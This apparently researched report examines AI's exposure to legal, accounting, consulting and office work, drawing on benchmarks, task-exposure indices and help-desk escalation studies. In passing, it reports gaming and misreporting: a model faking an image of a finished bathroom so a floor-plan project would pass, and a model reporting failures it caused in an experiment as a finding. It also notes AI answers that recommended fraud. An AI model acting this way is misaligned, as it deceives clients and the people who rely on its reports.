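In February 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won or tied 74% of the comparisons. In Mercor's own evaluation, the source of the figure in the table, several newer models score between 79% and 86% on GDPval's public tasks, but the same models score only 58% to 65% on a set that includes further tasks from Mercor's experts. The added tasks may be harder, or the models may have been exposed to the public ones in training. Either way, a firm can't assume that a model with a score in the eighties will do as well on the firm's own files.

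Comparing the AI's answer with a human's also has limits. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time. Much of the scoring therefore depends on taste. The hosts also say that 2.7% of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as recommending fraud. A win rate counts such an error the same as a clumsy paragraph, although the error would matter more to a client.

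The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $600. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 15.8% less than a year later. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, but Anthropic has since replaced it, so the best current models may do better.

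These results are weak evidence about law or tax. The designers chose projects whose results evaluators could inspect by eye or ear, so most involve design, video, architecture or 3D models. The index is more useful for showing that automatic grading can be too lenient. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of the finished bathroom. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the underlying 3D model.

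### Accounting and office administration

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to the daily work of a small practice. It describes ten invented companies, each at the end of a month, with accounting software, spreadsheets, invoices and contradictions planted in the files. Forty-two accounting experts helped create 160 tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records or posting a supplier's bill. The average task requires the model to find and read seven or eight files. The experts also wrote a checklist for each task, with about 14 yes-or-no items on average.

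A language model grades the answers. This is less of a concern here than it would be for the Remote Labor Index, because checking whether a figure on the list is right is much easier than judging a bathroom design. On 1,687 items that human experts had also marked, the grader matched their majority verdict 97.1% of the time.

When the test came out in July, Claude Fable 5 led, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 61.8%. These averages give credit for partly correct work, which may be of little use to a client. Benchek and colleagues therefore had nine models attempt every task eight times. The best model by this measure produced at least one fully correct answer on 21.5% of the tasks, and no model got all eight attempts right on more than 2.6%.

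If a model sometimes gets a reconciliation right, an accountant can use it for a first draft, but someone has to check whether the draft is correct. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on four professional accounting exams in 2023, but an exam question supplies the relevant facts, which an accountant has to find at a month-end close while also noticing when two documents disagree.

APEX-Agents covers the work of lawyers, consultants and bankers in a similar way, with irrelevant and duplicate files mixed in with the useful ones. The best score was 30% in February and is now 75.5%. Mercor revised the test in between, which may explain part of the rise.

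Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on administrative work in a small simulated company with customer records, email and spreadsheets. The graders ignore the model's reply and check only whether the right data ended up in the right place. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the human resources tasks, at 43.33%. Zapier sells automation software and Mercor sells expert-written tests, so both have a commercial interest in companies taking such scores seriously. The newest broad test, GDPx, has 206 tasks, including some in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra also led that test in late November.

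### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague.

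In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because every piece of work would have been sent back for revision or thrown out if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

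In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and none involves a client. However, the graders knew exactly what the work was for, while outside experts judging a GDPval answer usually do not.

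### A simulated worker

Expert-written tests are expensive, so they cover few occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) presents EconEvals, an attempt by Stanford researchers to cover nearly all occupations. For each O\*NET task, a language model plays a worker whom a labour economist is interviewing. The model invents a job and employer, splits the task into steps and estimates the minutes each step takes. It then reads a sample chatbot request and answer, and estimates the minutes this help would save at each step. The researchers repeat this three times and take the median saving.

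At the tax practice, the result for one client email might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Step | Minutes now | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email and identify the question | 5 | 2 |
| Find the client's figures in the firm's records | 10 | 0 |
| Check the rule | 5 | 4 |
| Write the reply | 10 | 8 |
| Have the partner read it | 5 | 0 |

The chatbot saves 14 of 35 minutes, or 40%. Wan and colleagues call a saving of 25% or more substantial, so this task counts as exposed by their measure, but not under the 2023 rubric, which has a 50% threshold. If the chatbot could also search the firm's records and save another eight minutes, the total saving would rise to 63%.

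By this method, workers in 46.6% of occupations could save substantial time on at least half their tasks, compared with 68.7% under a conventional rubric with the same cutoffs. For example, the rubric estimated a time saving of 80% to 100% for taking restaurant reservations. The simulation estimated no more than 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system or the telephone cannot do much for a host.

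No one timed real workers, and a model can misjudge how long a job takes. The method also covers only chatbots, not agents that can log into a firm's programs. The companion benchmarks, which are separate from the exposure estimate, are dated too. Wan and colleagues scored ten models on them, all far behind the current leaders: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google; Meta's Llama 3.3 70B; and DeepSeek-V3.1. The 46.6% is therefore probably too low for the AI of late 2026, unless the simulated workers' time estimates inflated it.

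### Why capability, test scores and use diverge

Wan and colleagues compared their estimates with records of Claude's use and found that Claude was used little or not at all for 5,681 of the 7,159 tasks they rated as exposed (79.4%). For example, architects could have a model summarise contract clauses, but hardly any such work appears in the records.

Part of this gap comes from how use is measured. A task counts as having low use if it makes up less than 0.0025% of work conversations on Claude's website and apps. A small profession's tasks could fall below that threshold even if its members used Claude every day, and a large profession's tasks could do so if its members relied on ChatGPT instead. The true share of neglected tasks is therefore probably smaller than 79.4%, though nobody can say by how much without records from the other companies.

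Privacy rules and proprietary systems (software and databases that a chatbot cannot reach) also contributed to the gap. They were the next most common reasons the simulated workers lost time, after physical work and live contact with people. Such rules and systems are common in professional services. An accountant may not be allowed to paste a client's bank statements into a public chatbot, and the practice's tax software may block outside programs.

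Missing context is harder to fix with a software connection. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* examines why a model could not have answered emails that one researcher received over a year. Often the model would have lacked information, such as what two people had said in an earlier conversation or whether the researcher wanted the job on offer. Tests usually remove this difficulty. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval provides everything the model needs at the start, and that none of the three tests they examined allows questions from the model partway through. When a client writes "same as last year, but with the flat", the accountant may have to ring the client to find out which flat.

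But better access alone would not close the gap. The models in APEX-Accounting had the files and the accounting software, yet they still failed, and reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of the failures that researchers classified in the three best models. A more elaborate setup modelled on a real company's system raised scores by only 1.2 points on average.

Firms also adopt slowly for reasons that have little to do with the model. Anthropic lists legal limits, software requirements and the need for a person to verify the output. Its example is authorising drug refills, a task the 2023 raters considered fully exposed but for which Anthropic had seen no use of Claude. Wan and colleagues add that firms usually need time to develop the skills and routines for a new general-purpose technology.

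Firms can also adopt AI suddenly, one task at a time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A better score may change little in the office while a model's output still needs fixing, but even a small improvement gives the firm a reason to hand the task over if it makes the output good enough to use as it stands.

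## Which advisory and administrative tasks are most exposed

In professional services, the highest exposure scores go to tasks that involve reading documents and producing another, such as preparing a legal brief or comparing competitors' prices. Tasks that mainly involve dealing with people in real time, such as arguing a case in court or negotiating pay, score at or near zero. Nearly every professional job includes both kinds of task, so a single score for the whole job hides the difference.

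*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores for 923 occupations from the 2023 ratings, counting every task equally. Professional jobs have similar scores. Management analysts, O\*NET's name for management consultants, average 0.41, lawyers 0.43 and human resources managers 0.48. Paralegals, market research analysts and personal financial advisers average 0.50, and receptionists 0.53. Mediators, actuaries, interior designers and hotel desk clerks also score exactly 0.50, although their work has little in common.

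### High and low tasks in each role

Most of the scored tasks in the table are examples that Mouchel and colleagues give from the MIT index. Some are similar tasks from other occupations, named in brackets. Entries marked "rubric" are examples from the instructions for the rating models, so they show how the index treats a kind of work but are not scores for that job.

| Role | Higher-scoring tasks | Lower-scoring tasks |
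|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and paralegals | Prepare briefs and opinions and file appeals; read pleadings to establish the facts (judges); prepare documents that transfer property or shares | Present cases to judges and juries; meet clients to discuss a case |
| Accountants, auditors, tax preparers and bookkeepers | Fill in forms (rubric); clean up a spreadsheet (rubric); prepare structured reports (rubric) | Inspect a site for compliance with regulations (construction managers); give regulated sign-off in person (rubric) |
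| Management consultants and market analysts | Gather and analyse data on competitors; build a presentation from notes (rubric) | Present to stakeholders in person (rubric); interview people and keep track of their answers (statistical assistants) |
| Financial advisers | Compare documented options (rubric); research a question on the web and cite sources (rubric) | Recommend products to suit a customer's needs (wholesale sales representatives); advise someone on a course of treatment (chiropractors) |
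| Human resources and office support staff | Read source documents and enter the data; schedule meetings (rubric); draft and send messages (rubric) | Negotiate bargaining agreements; operate a switchboard |

In law, preparing briefs and reading pleadings both score 1.00, the maximum. Singulariki's *Legal and Related Associate Professionals*, a web page that republishes ILO scores, lists the transfer of property and shares as the most exposed task in the group that includes paralegals. Collab365's *Paralegals and legal assistants*, from a commercial website with its own scoring, ranks client meetings as the least exposed. The Collab365 ranking is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the MIT index's score of zero for courtroom presentation. Anthropic also lists representing clients in court among the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

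Accountants score high on almost every measure. In 2023 GPT-4 rated none of the tasks of accountants and auditors as E0 (no exposure), so their score reaches 100% if software-dependent tasks count in full. CSEP's *Which jobs are at risk from AI* reviews a dashboard by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that gives accountants 8 out of 10, and market research analysts and general office clerks 9. MIT CTL's *AI's impact on jobs* (2026) also lists accounting and law among the fields with significant exposure on the university's map. Whether an accountant's task counts as directly exposed depends on where the figures are. Under the MIT rubric, cleaning up a spreadsheet is E1, structuring data from a screenshot is E3, and drawing precise answers from a company's internal systems is E2.

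Market analysts and consultants depend on both public and private information. Gathering data on competitors' prices and sales scores 1.00, since much of that data is on the web. Sales managers have the seemingly similar task of monitoring customers' preferences, but one of the MIT models classified it as E2 because the slow part was combining data from the firm's internal systems.

The closest published example for financial advisers is the sales task of recommending products according to customers' needs, which scores only 0.16 in the calibrated MIT index and 0.36 in the plain average. An AI agent can compare two pension plans quickly if it has the documents, but an adviser also has to find out what the client wants and how much loss they could bear.

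Office support contains some of the most exposed jobs. Data entry keyers, who mainly read source documents and enter the data, are near the top of Anthropic's observed exposure measure. Even after Anthropic adjusted its coverage figures in January 2026 for how often Claude succeeds at each task, Claude could still do a large part of their job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) combine three measures of what AI could do with two based on records of its use, and sort 831 occupations into four groups. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the highest group contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives.

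### Where the MIT index departs from the 2023 ratings

When software-dependent tasks count for half, the calibrated MIT index lowers the scores of 65% of occupations by at least 0.05 and raises the scores of only 7% by at least that much. Most of the increases are in analytical and document-heavy jobs.

| Occupation or group | 2023 ratings | MIT index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
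| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Legal occupations | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Business and financial occupations | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The starting figure for paralegals is slightly higher than the 0.50 in Frank and colleagues' list because the MIT comparison gives some tasks more weight than others.

Scores for paralegals and market research analysts rise because a task's score doubles when it moves from E2 to E1. Mouchel and colleagues describe the 1,375 tasks that made that move across the economy as document, research and analysis work that an agent can now do with a web browser and ordinary office software. In 2023, a chatbot needed extra software to read a long file or look up a current price. If all of the market research analysts' tasks had been in E2, tasks taking up at least 78% of their time would have had to move to E1 for their score to reach 0.89.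 Some legal research stays in E2 under the rubric, because a tool that searches a law firm's own case archive needs a connection to the firm's records.

Court reporters fall for a different reason. They turn speech into text, and GPT-4 rated nearly all of that work as exposed, but the MIT rubric gives more weight to being present while people speak. Mouchel and colleagues cite court reporters as an example of a job limited by physical or real-time work. AI has certainly not become worse at transcription since 2023, and the rubric allows the worker a laptop with a microphone, so a score of 0.21 seems too low for producing a transcript. Courts' rules about who may make the official record probably protect court reporters more than any technical limit does.

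The legal group's average rises because document work such as briefs went up, even though courtroom presentations went down. The group has only a handful of equally weighted occupations, so the jump for paralegals has a large effect on the average. The fall for court reporters doesn't affect it, because the US classification places them with media workers. Business and financial occupations rise by only 0.03. Market research raises their average, but the group also includes property appraisers, claims adjusters and event planners, whose inspections and meetings probably hold it down.

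Office and administrative support has one of the largest falls in exposure. Across the economy, 535 tasks dropped from direct exposure to none. Many of them involve reporting, announcing, explaining or providing something to someone in real time, which receptionists and clerks do a lot. One task for telephone operators, watching signal lights and connecting calls, fell from 1 to 0. A further 1,099 tasks dropped from direct exposure to the classes that need extra software or image capabilities, often because the information is in a system that an ordinary agent cannot search reliably.

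Anthropic increasingly sees requests from companies' own software to do the main tasks of customer service representatives. The MIT rubric, however, puts a support console that pulls up live customer records in E2, which gets half credit, because it needs a custom connection. Many firms already have this kind of software, so the rubric understates their exposure in customer service.

There is limited evidence that the new labels are better. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, evaluators preferred labels based on retrieved documents to labels based on a model's general knowledge in over 72% of cases where the two disagreed. Later evaluations compared the index with the 2023 ratings, but Mouchel and colleagues did not count these as evidence because they had chosen many cases in which their own label had a visible advantage.

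### What raises and lowers a task's score

The tasks with the highest scores start and end with text or data. For example, a lawyer preparing a brief reads statutes, judgments and statements, then writes a document, and a market analyst turns published prices into a report. The agent can receive all the inputs and return the result through a screen.

Tasks with known rules are also more likely to be exposed, because a published standard makes it easier to tell whether the result is as good as a professional's, which the halving test requires. A tax form has fixed boxes and published instructions, and a brief has to follow the court's requirements and rely on existing law. Exposed tasks do not have to be mechanical, though, since the MIT rubric also puts breaking down an ambiguous problem and outlining a negotiating strategy in E1.

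The time a task takes includes the time spent checking the result. Suppose a junior at the hypothetical tax practice needs 60 minutes to prepare a schedule of expenses, and a model can draft one in 2 minutes. If the junior can check the draft in 20 minutes by comparing its totals with the bank records, the task takes 22 minutes and passes the halving test. If the junior has to spend 40 minutes going back through every receipt, the task takes 42 minutes and fails, even though the draft is just as good.

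The choice of model also matters more for advice than for record-keeping. Wan and colleagues had a language model compare ten models' answers with those of a reference model across a range of work activities. The models differed most on activities that involved instructing or advising, and least on verification and record maintenance. All three record-maintenance activities were in the bottom fifth for variation. A practice might therefore be able to use a cheap model for filing notes but need a better one for advice. However, the judging model may have missed small differences between answers about records, and newer models may differ less on advice.

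Tasks done in person or in live conversation usually score low. Under the MIT rubric, work has no exposure if it is mostly physical or depends on interaction that text cannot replace. This includes speeches and presentations, even when AI could write the speech. Negotiation also scores low because most of the time goes to the exchange between the parties.

A task that requires private facts gets a lower score but can still be exposed. It moves to E2 if software could retrieve those facts, such as a client's past returns. Software cannot retrieve facts that no one has recorded, such as what two siblings really want from the family company.

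Requiring an authorized person to sign protects the decision from automation more than it protects the work leading up to it. For example, only a judge can rule on a motion, but reading the pleadings has an exposure score of 1.00.

The four protections often apply to different parts of the same case. When the tax authority disputes the builder's deduction, an agent can look up the rule and draft a reply. But the builder may have the only record of why he bought the van, the partner has to talk to the tax officer, and someone with authority has to accept a settlement. A task labelled "resolve tax disputes" would probably score zero if the talks took longest, even though drafting the reply might take a quarter of the time it used to.

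Records of Claude's use partly support this pattern. Among the tasks that GPT-4 rated E2 in 2023, the records show use for 26.2% of those that the MIT index raised to E1, 13.6% of those that stayed in E2 or moved to E3, and 12.5% of those that fell to E0. Among tasks originally rated E1, the figures are 29.6% for those that stayed, 16.2% for those that fell one step, and 8.6% for those that fell to E0. Mouchel and colleagues fitted the index to the same records, but they chose only the weights for seven models, so the match is still informative. The small gap between 13.6% and 12.5% shows that the index is better at identifying the most exposed tasks than at identifying those people never use AI for.

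### Cases that break the pattern

All seven MIT models put interviewing people and keeping track of their responses, a task of statistical assistants, in E0 (no exposure), yet Claude's records show that people use it for this task. Live conversation should protect the interviewing, but keeping track of responses is text work, which may explain some of the use. An interview can also become a written questionnaire, or a chatbot can conduct it, so that nobody has to be present. O\*NET's information on working conditions describes how people do a job now. If clients come to prefer typing their questions at midnight to visiting an office, the need to be present will protect jobs much less.

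The same problem affects the sales task that stands in for financial advice. The calibrated index rates recommending products as unexposed (E0), but records of Claude use show that people use AI for it. The index gives the same rating to 304 tasks with recorded use, and all seven models agreed on only 46 of them. On Anthropic's scale from 0.5 (assisted) to 1 (automated), the median for the 304 tasks was 0.91, the same as for all tasks with recorded use, so most of the use was more than light assistance. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a task will stay with people, particularly if the models disagreed about it.

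By contrast, the MIT index appears to overstate the exposure of professional licence renewal. The task involves text and known rules, and the index raised it from E0 to E1. But most of the time goes to the issuing authority's process, which faster paperwork does not shorten. Mouchel and colleagues consider the new label an apparent error. The same would apply to a company registration that takes an accountant ten minutes to fill in and an official three weeks to approve.

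Older technology can also replace people in tasks that language models do not affect. The switchboard task scores zero in the MIT index, which measures exposure to AI agents, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of telephone operators will fall by nearly 28% by 2035 because companies are using automated phone systems.

### What an average hides

Two jobs can have the same average exposure score but very different task scores. Management analysts average 0.409 over 11 tasks in the 2023 ratings, so their task scores add up to 4.5. The table shows two hypothetical jobs with the same total, one with exposure spread across most tasks and one with it concentrated in a few.

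| | Spread job | Concentrated job |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a chatbot alone can speed up (score 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Tasks that need extra software (score ½) | 9 | 1 |
| Unexposed tasks (score 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Average, with software-dependent tasks at ½ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average, chatbot alone | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Average, with software-dependent tasks in full | 0.82 | 0.45 |

A consultant in the spread job gains little from an ordinary chatbot, but could do nine tasks in half the time if the firm connected a model to its systems. A consultant in the concentrated job can already speed up four tasks with a chatbot, and the connection would add only one more. A firm deciding whether to pay for the connection needs to know which of these jobs its consultants have, which it cannot learn from the average of 0.41.

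AI does not speed up every task slightly in either job. The halving test counts any saving below its threshold as zero, so a study can detect small savings across all tasks only by estimating the time saved in minutes, as Wan and colleagues do.

Published scores show signs of both patterns. Market research analysts score 0.50 in both Frank and colleagues' plain average and the weighted figures for the MIT comparison. This would happen if all their tasks were rated E2, because reweighting identical scores does not change the average. Paralegals move from 0.50 to 0.53, which suggests that their ratings varied more. Collab365 gives paralegals 47 out of 100, but few of their tasks are half exposed. It places 49% of their work in tasks that are shifting to AI, 42% in tasks that will stay with people and 8% in between.

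Economists disagree about whether AI exposure affects employment more when it is spread across a job's tasks or concentrated in a few. Anthropic cites a 2025 paper in which Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentration in certain tasks can counteract this. It also cites Gans and Goldfarb, who show that if a job's tasks depend closely on one another, employment may change only once AI has reached all of them to some degree. Both arguments suggest that the job with exposure spread across its tasks is more vulnerable once the software exists. But the usual index ranks the two jobs equally, and an index of chatbots alone ranks the job with concentrated exposure as more exposed.

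Anthropic still uses average exposure in its employment study, both for simplicity and because it expects large effects to appear first in the jobs with the highest averages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that all five measures behind its categories treat the parts of a job as independent, so they miss bottlenecks and tasks that depend on each other. A paralegal who drafts documents in half the time may still have to wait for a client meeting before finishing any of them.

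## How routine queries pass from machine to person

A firm that lets software answer routine queries must also decide what happens to those the software can't finish. An automated advice desk takes in a query, determines whether the software may answer it, retrieves the rules and the client's facts, writes an answer and checks for signs of trouble. If there are any, the desk escalates the query to a person, who takes it over and completes it.

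### From intake to human completion

Suppose a sole trader emails the hypothetical tax practice to ask when her return is due, and adds that she was in Spain until March. Her question about the deadline is routine, but her time in Spain may not be a routine matter because it could change where she owes tax.

Intake fails if the software can't work out what the client wants. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes public trials of an assistant that uses the British government's published guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits and visas. Some people phrased their questions in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some got no answer. The developers then had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. For the sole trader, a useful clarifying question would be whether she earned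 anything in Spain.

The desk then sorts the query. IBM's human resources assistant, AskHR, uses language models to classify each employee's question and send it to a subject area such as benefits or payroll, according to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*. Some subjects go to a person by rule. Burleigh (2024) reports that AskHR directs staff to a human resources leader if they bring up low performance or misconduct. Such rules work only if the software recognises the subject. If it files the trader's email under "deadlines", nobody at the practice will learn that the email mentions Spain.

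The software needs both the rules and the facts of the case to answer a query. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains that Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice in England and Wales, at first searched only two trusted websites, which did not always cover specialised welfare or debt cases. GOV.UK Chat cannot access personal records, and some of its testers wanted an adviser who could. IBM connected AskHR to its payroll and personnel systems, so the tool can show employees their payslips. With similar access to the trader's file, the practice's software might find that she declared rental income from Spain last year.

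Even with the right sources, the answer may be wrong or incomplete. GOV.UK Chat reached 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest test. Its assessors were strict, and the answers they marked inaccurate often covered only part of the question. The trader could easily get such an answer, one that gives the correct deadline but leaves out Spain.

A risk check can be a program that watches for warning signs or a person who reads the draft. Programs can raise false alarms. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 staff at a Chinese power company's call centre, where an emotion detector often mistook normal speaking volume for a bad attitude and most of the staff ignored it. Human checks cause queues. Supervisors at Citizens Advice review every answer Caddy drafts, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves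 to avoid the wait.

A chatbot can pass a query to a person only if staff are there to take it. In March 2026 GOV.UK Chat still could not hand users over to staff, though the Government Digital Service was working on it. A failed exchange with a bot can also affect the conversation with the person who takes over. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment with 138 customer service agents and over 250,000 conversations. Agents who received AI-written suggestions replied 22% faster, but customers who had just come from a failed bot suspected that very fast replies came from another bot. Their mood improved when the human agent took longer.

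In the last step, a person may only have to correct a draft. Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, used a model to draft letters confirming what advisers had told clients. In two pilots with over 500 letters, someone had to read each letter to check it, but advisers could send more than 45% unchanged and another 47% after no more than two or three minutes of editing.

### How much staff time the machine saves

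An invented desk receives 1,000 queries a month. Staff spend 8 minutes on each of 700 routine queries and 20 minutes on each of 300 harder ones, which makes 11,600 minutes in total, or 11.6 minutes per query. Now the machine takes the 700, and staff check a tenth of its answers for 4 minutes each:

70 × 4 + 300 × 20 = 6,280 minutes

The machine handles 70% of the queries, but staff time falls by only 46%. The routine queries were quick, so they had taken up just 48% of staff time, and the checks take a little of the time saved.

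The average query that reaches a person now takes 20 minutes instead of 11.6, so a member of staff who used to finish about five queries an hour, most of them easy, now finishes three hard ones. If a manager still expects five an hour, the staff will seem slower.

### The wrong answer that nobody escalates

The 46% saving depends on the machine's answers being right. If one in ten is wrong, 70 clients a month would receive a wrong answer without checks. Checking a random tenth of the answers would catch about 7 of these errors, if the reviewers recognise every error they see, and the other 63 would go out. If each of those 63 later took a person 84 minutes to correct, there would be no saving. Staff could instead check all 700 answers, but this would reduce the saving to 24%.

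The other safeguards don't help much when the bot gives a wrong answer. A client who asks about a rule usually can't tell that the answer is wrong, because she doesn't know the rule. She thanks the bot and leaves, so a program that checks for frustration or a change of subject detects nothing. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, warns that incorrect answers from the US Internal Revenue Service's chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. The agency may not know how often this happens. According to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable.

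Many firms judge a help desk by containment, the share of queries that end without being passed to a person. IBM reports 94% for common questions to AskHR. But a query also counts as contained if the employee gives up or acts on a wrong answer. To measure accuracy, someone has to read a sample of answers and grade them against the rules. The Government Digital Service did this for 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in its larger trial.

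A person may not give a better answer, though. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual tax and just over half of those about business tax or benefits. The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie. It got two right, while other public AI tools got five, according to a passage of the audit quoted in Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025).

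Six questions are too few for a ranking, and Charlie was an older, rule-based program, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The Canada Revenue Agency was already expanding a generative chatbot from 6,000 to more than 18,000 of its web pages, according to its notes for the *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Still, the audit shows that sending a query to a person makes the answer safer only if that person knows the rule.

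### Alibaba's experiment with AI agents

The most detailed evidence on handovers comes from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the last 17 days of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that talked to customers by itself, while the other 345 worked as before.

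The agent took only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total, and followed the same written procedures as the staff. A worker supervised each of these chats and also handled other chats from start to finish. One program checked for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests the agent could not deal with. Either program could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted.

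Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or in repeat contacts, meaning customers who returned with the same problem within seven days. In the chats that were eligible for the AI agent, duration fell by about 15%, but ratings dropped by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives the fall in duration as 16.8% because it prints changes in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large falls and understates large rises.)

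The effect on repeat contacts is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In the main analysis, which compares workers day by day, repeat contacts for eligible chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, but that rise could be due to chance. In an hour-by-hour comparison, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues studied the handovers by matching 11,069 agent-started chats with similar chats that people handled alone. The table shows the differences, with durations converted to ordinary percentages.

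| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: a program found the request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: a program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
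| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

In 65% of these chats, a person took over from the agent, even though Alibaba had picked the chats as suitable for it. At that rate, staff at the invented desk would have to handle 455 of its 700 routine queries. If they spent the usual 8 minutes on each of these and checked a tenth of the rest, the desk would save 16% of staff time instead of 46%. The Alibaba agent used 2024 technology, and a current one would probably finish more chats, but a firm should measure its own escalation rate before it plans around a 46% saving.

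When the agent escalated a technical chat, the worker took longer than a colleague who had handled a similar chat from the start, but customers were just as satisfied and no more likely to come back. When the agent finished alone, customers rated the chat much lower but did not come back more often. The researchers attributed the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, since it seemed to solve problems about as well as people did.

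Emotional escalations went badly, and workers seemed to put less effort into them. After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations. They also asked for less information and offered weaker solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in technical escalations. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought the chat could no longer be saved. The researchers also cite the workers' smaller share of the exchanges as evidence of less effort, but this evidence is weaker because a worker who joins late will have a smaller share however hard they try.

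Timing probably explains part of the difference. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, whereas technical and worker-initiated ones came much earlier. A desk could therefore let clients ask for a person at any point, or escalate after one failed answer instead of waiting until the client is angry. However, the experiment did not assign the timing at random. The matching accounted for the customer's mood in the first message, but not for who would lose patience later, so some customers in emotional escalations might have given anyone a low rating.

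The chats that the agent did not handle improved a little, with duration falling by about 2% and ratings rising by 0.09 points. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often and spent six seconds less on other chats during each one. These chats made up 94% of the total, so by rough arithmetic they account for well over half of the overall gain in speed. Pay may also have played a part, since the paper describes a quality bonus for the chats that people handled themselves, but not for those eligible for the agent.

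If Alibaba gave supervision to a separate team, that team might step in sooner, but the people handling the other chats would probably lose this benefit.

### When AI only assists staff

Alibaba had tried a more cautious arrangement earlier in 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. About half received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore.

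Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points. These averages include the many chats in which agents ignored the assistant's suggestions. On an average day, agents used them in only about 29% of chats. Using the suggestions is estimated to shorten a chat by 4.1% and raise its rating by 0.18 points. Repeat contacts within three days did not change.

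Customers gave higher ratings when AI helped a person write to them, and lower ratings when AI wrote to them directly. Having AI write directly saved much more time per chat. The two experiments covered different workers and different mixes of problems, so the gap between the ratings is only a rough guide to how much removing the person lowers them. AI did not clearly reduce repeat contacts in either experiment.

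Agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment gained most from the assistant, but among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. When these top agents used the suggestions, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly, perhaps because the tool interrupted a routine that already worked.

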